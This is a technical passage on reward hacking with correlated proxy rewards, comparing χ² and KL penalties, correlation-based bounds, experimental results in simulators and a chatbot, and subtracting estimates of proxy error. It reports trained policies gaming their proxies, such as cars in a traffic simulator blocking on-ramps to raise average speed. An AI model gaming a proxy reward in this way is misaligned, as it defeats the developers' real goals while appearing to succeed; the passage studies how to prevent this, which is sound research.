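The χ² divergence is the variance under π₀ of the ratio w = π/π₀. It grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy makes rare outputs common. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats but a χ² divergence of 100.

Let both rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under π₀. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is then

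E_π[r] ≥ ( E_π[r̂] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) ) / ρ

A follow-up by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, finds the lowest expected true reward that is consistent with the correlation:

E_π[r] ≥ ρE_π[r̂] − √(1 − ρ²) × √( χ² − E_π[r̂]² )

To derive this, we write the true reward as ρr̂ + √(1 − ρ²)z, where z has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with r̂ under π₀. We can similarly split w into a linear function of the score and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The linear part accounts for the whole gain in score, and the remainder has variance χ² − E_π[r̂]². Only the remainder can change the average of z, which is lowest when z is a negative multiple of the remainder. The second bound is therefore exact, so it is never lower than the first.

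The remainder disappears if w is a linear function of the score. The true reward then rises by exactly ρ times the gain in score, however the proxy's errors are arranged. Optimizing the score with a χ² penalty produces such a policy until the lowest-scoring outputs reach probability zero. If we also measure the worst case at equal χ² divergence instead of equal KL, the share of the worst case stays at γ, the correlation between error and score, as long as neither policy has removed any outputs. (The general χ² bound on excess error, σ_e√χ², holds even for heavy-tailed error if the variance is finite, and there are related bounds based on Rényi divergences.)

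An exponential tilt, by contrast, is far from linear at large budgets. The table compares the two kinds of reweighting at the same KL divergence in the four-output example, where the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.66.

| Reweighting, at 0.93 nats | χ² | Probability of D | True reward guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | True reward guaranteed by Liu and colleagues | Actual true reward |
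|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in the score | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Exponential in the score | 5.2 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The linear policy in the table multiplies each probability by the output's score divided by 0.41, which reduces A's probability to zero. This policy also maximizes Liu and colleagues' bound for this proxy. Weakening the χ² penalty would shift probability from B and C to D until the policy produced D every time, just as weakening the KL penalty does.

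### Testing the χ² penalty

In tasks that involve a sequence of actions, small changes to each action can add up to a large change in outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in how often the policy visits each combination of situation and action. They train a separate network to estimate this divergence. When a chatbot writes a single response, the penalty is equivalent to penalizing changes in the distribution of responses.

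The method was tested in a small grid world, a chatbot and three simulators. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on total commuting time. Without a penalty, the controlled cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move faster.

| True reward | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
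| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The χ² penalty did best in every row, but the difference for the chatbot is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. Each entry also uses the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which developers would not normally know.

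Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize their bound in the same five environments. This raised the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, from −19,600 to −268 in traffic and from −1.84 to −0.10 for the chatbot, in standard deviations under the reference policy. Compared with the earlier method, the actual true reward was lower in traffic, tomato watering and the chatbot, and higher in the other two environments.

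These worst cases are still negative in all five environments. The reference policy scores zero on the same measure, because it has no gain in score and no divergence. The new policies were therefore worse than no training by the standard they were trained to meet, even though their actual true reward improved.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many implausible rewards. The worst case then became positive in traffic (0.20) and pandemic response (0.65). It became negative again (−0.12 and −0.17) when the features were those of the actual true reward, some of which the proxy lacked.

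### What a correlation under the reference leaves uncovered

The main weakness of both methods is that outputs too rare to affect an estimated correlation can still cause most of the loss in true reward. In the four-output example, a sample with no D and the other outputs in their usual proportions gives a correlation of 0.82 instead of 0.66. The sample also underestimates the standard deviation of the true reward, which is needed to convert the bounds from standard deviations to units of reward. If π₀ never produces an output, the correlation does not restrict that output's true reward, and the bounds do not apply to policies that produce it.

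Laidlaw and colleagues consider it a strength of their definition that proxy and true reward can differ by any amount where the reference rarely goes, because real proxies fail in this way. The penalty is meant to keep the policy out of those regions, but how strong it must be depends on ρ. When Liu and colleagues tried nine values of ρ in the traffic simulator, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced policies better than the reference. They suggest estimating ρ from labelled reference samples and using the lower end of the confidence interval. This allows for ordinary sampling noise but not for an exploit that the sample is very unlikely to contain.

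### Subtracting an estimate of the error

Developers could also estimate the proxy's error and subtract the estimate ê from the score. The remaining error is d = e − ê, and the new score is r + d. At small budgets, excess error is proportional to the covariance between error and score, which changes from Cov₀(e, r̂) to

Cov₀(d, r + d) = Var₀(d) + Cov₀(r, d)

This is zero if the estimate is perfect. It is also zero if an imperfect estimate equals the average error given all the estimator's inputs, including the score, because the new score is then calibrated. If the score is the only input, the best estimate is g(r̂), and subtracting it gives the repaired score G(r̂).

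Suppose the estimate is the true error plus independent noise. The new covariance is the variance of that noise, so subtraction helps only if this variance is below Cov₀(e, r̂). In the four-output example the covariance is 0.101, so the noise must have a standard deviation below 0.32. The error's standard deviation is 0.41, so subtracting a fairly informative estimate could still make the covariance larger. Optimization would then favor outputs whose error the estimator underestimates.

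An estimate can also be accurate on common errors and miss rare ones. Suppose it correctly assigns C an error of 1 but wrongly assigns D an error of 0. Subtracting this estimate from the proxy halves the covariance and lowers γ from 0.48 to 0.35. At 0.144 nats, the true reward is then 0.47 instead of 0.43. With more optimization, the true reward still falls below its starting value, though this happens at 1.30 nats instead of 0.98, and the policy still ends up producing only D.

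A result from Sargood and colleagues limits how much such mistakes can cost at small θ. Let μ be the best possible prediction of the true reward from the available information, σ_μ its standard deviation under π₀, and f the root-mean-square difference between the corrected score and μ. To leading order in θ, the gain in true reward is at least

θσ_μ(σ_μ − f)

An imperfect correction is therefore still sure to help at first if f is below σ_μ. For example, if the true reward has variance 1 and the available information explains 70% of it, a perfect fit gains 0.70θ and a fit with f = 0.5 gains at least 0.28θ. The gain is 0.28θ when the correction only shrinks every score toward the mean, and a larger θ would undo that shrinkage. The bound does not protect against D, because f is measured under π₀ and the bound holds only for weak optimization.

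A more basic objection is that the true reward equals the score minus the error, so anyone who could estimate the error well could estimate the true reward equally well and would not need the old proxy. The best defense of subtracting an estimate of the error is that errors may follow a simpler pattern than quality does. In the clinical experiment, eight labelled notes were enough to produce a rule against invented vital signs, which corrected much of the proxy's error. Learning to judge clinical notes from scratch would have taken far more labels. The rule still depended, however, on the experts seeing notes with invented vital signs.
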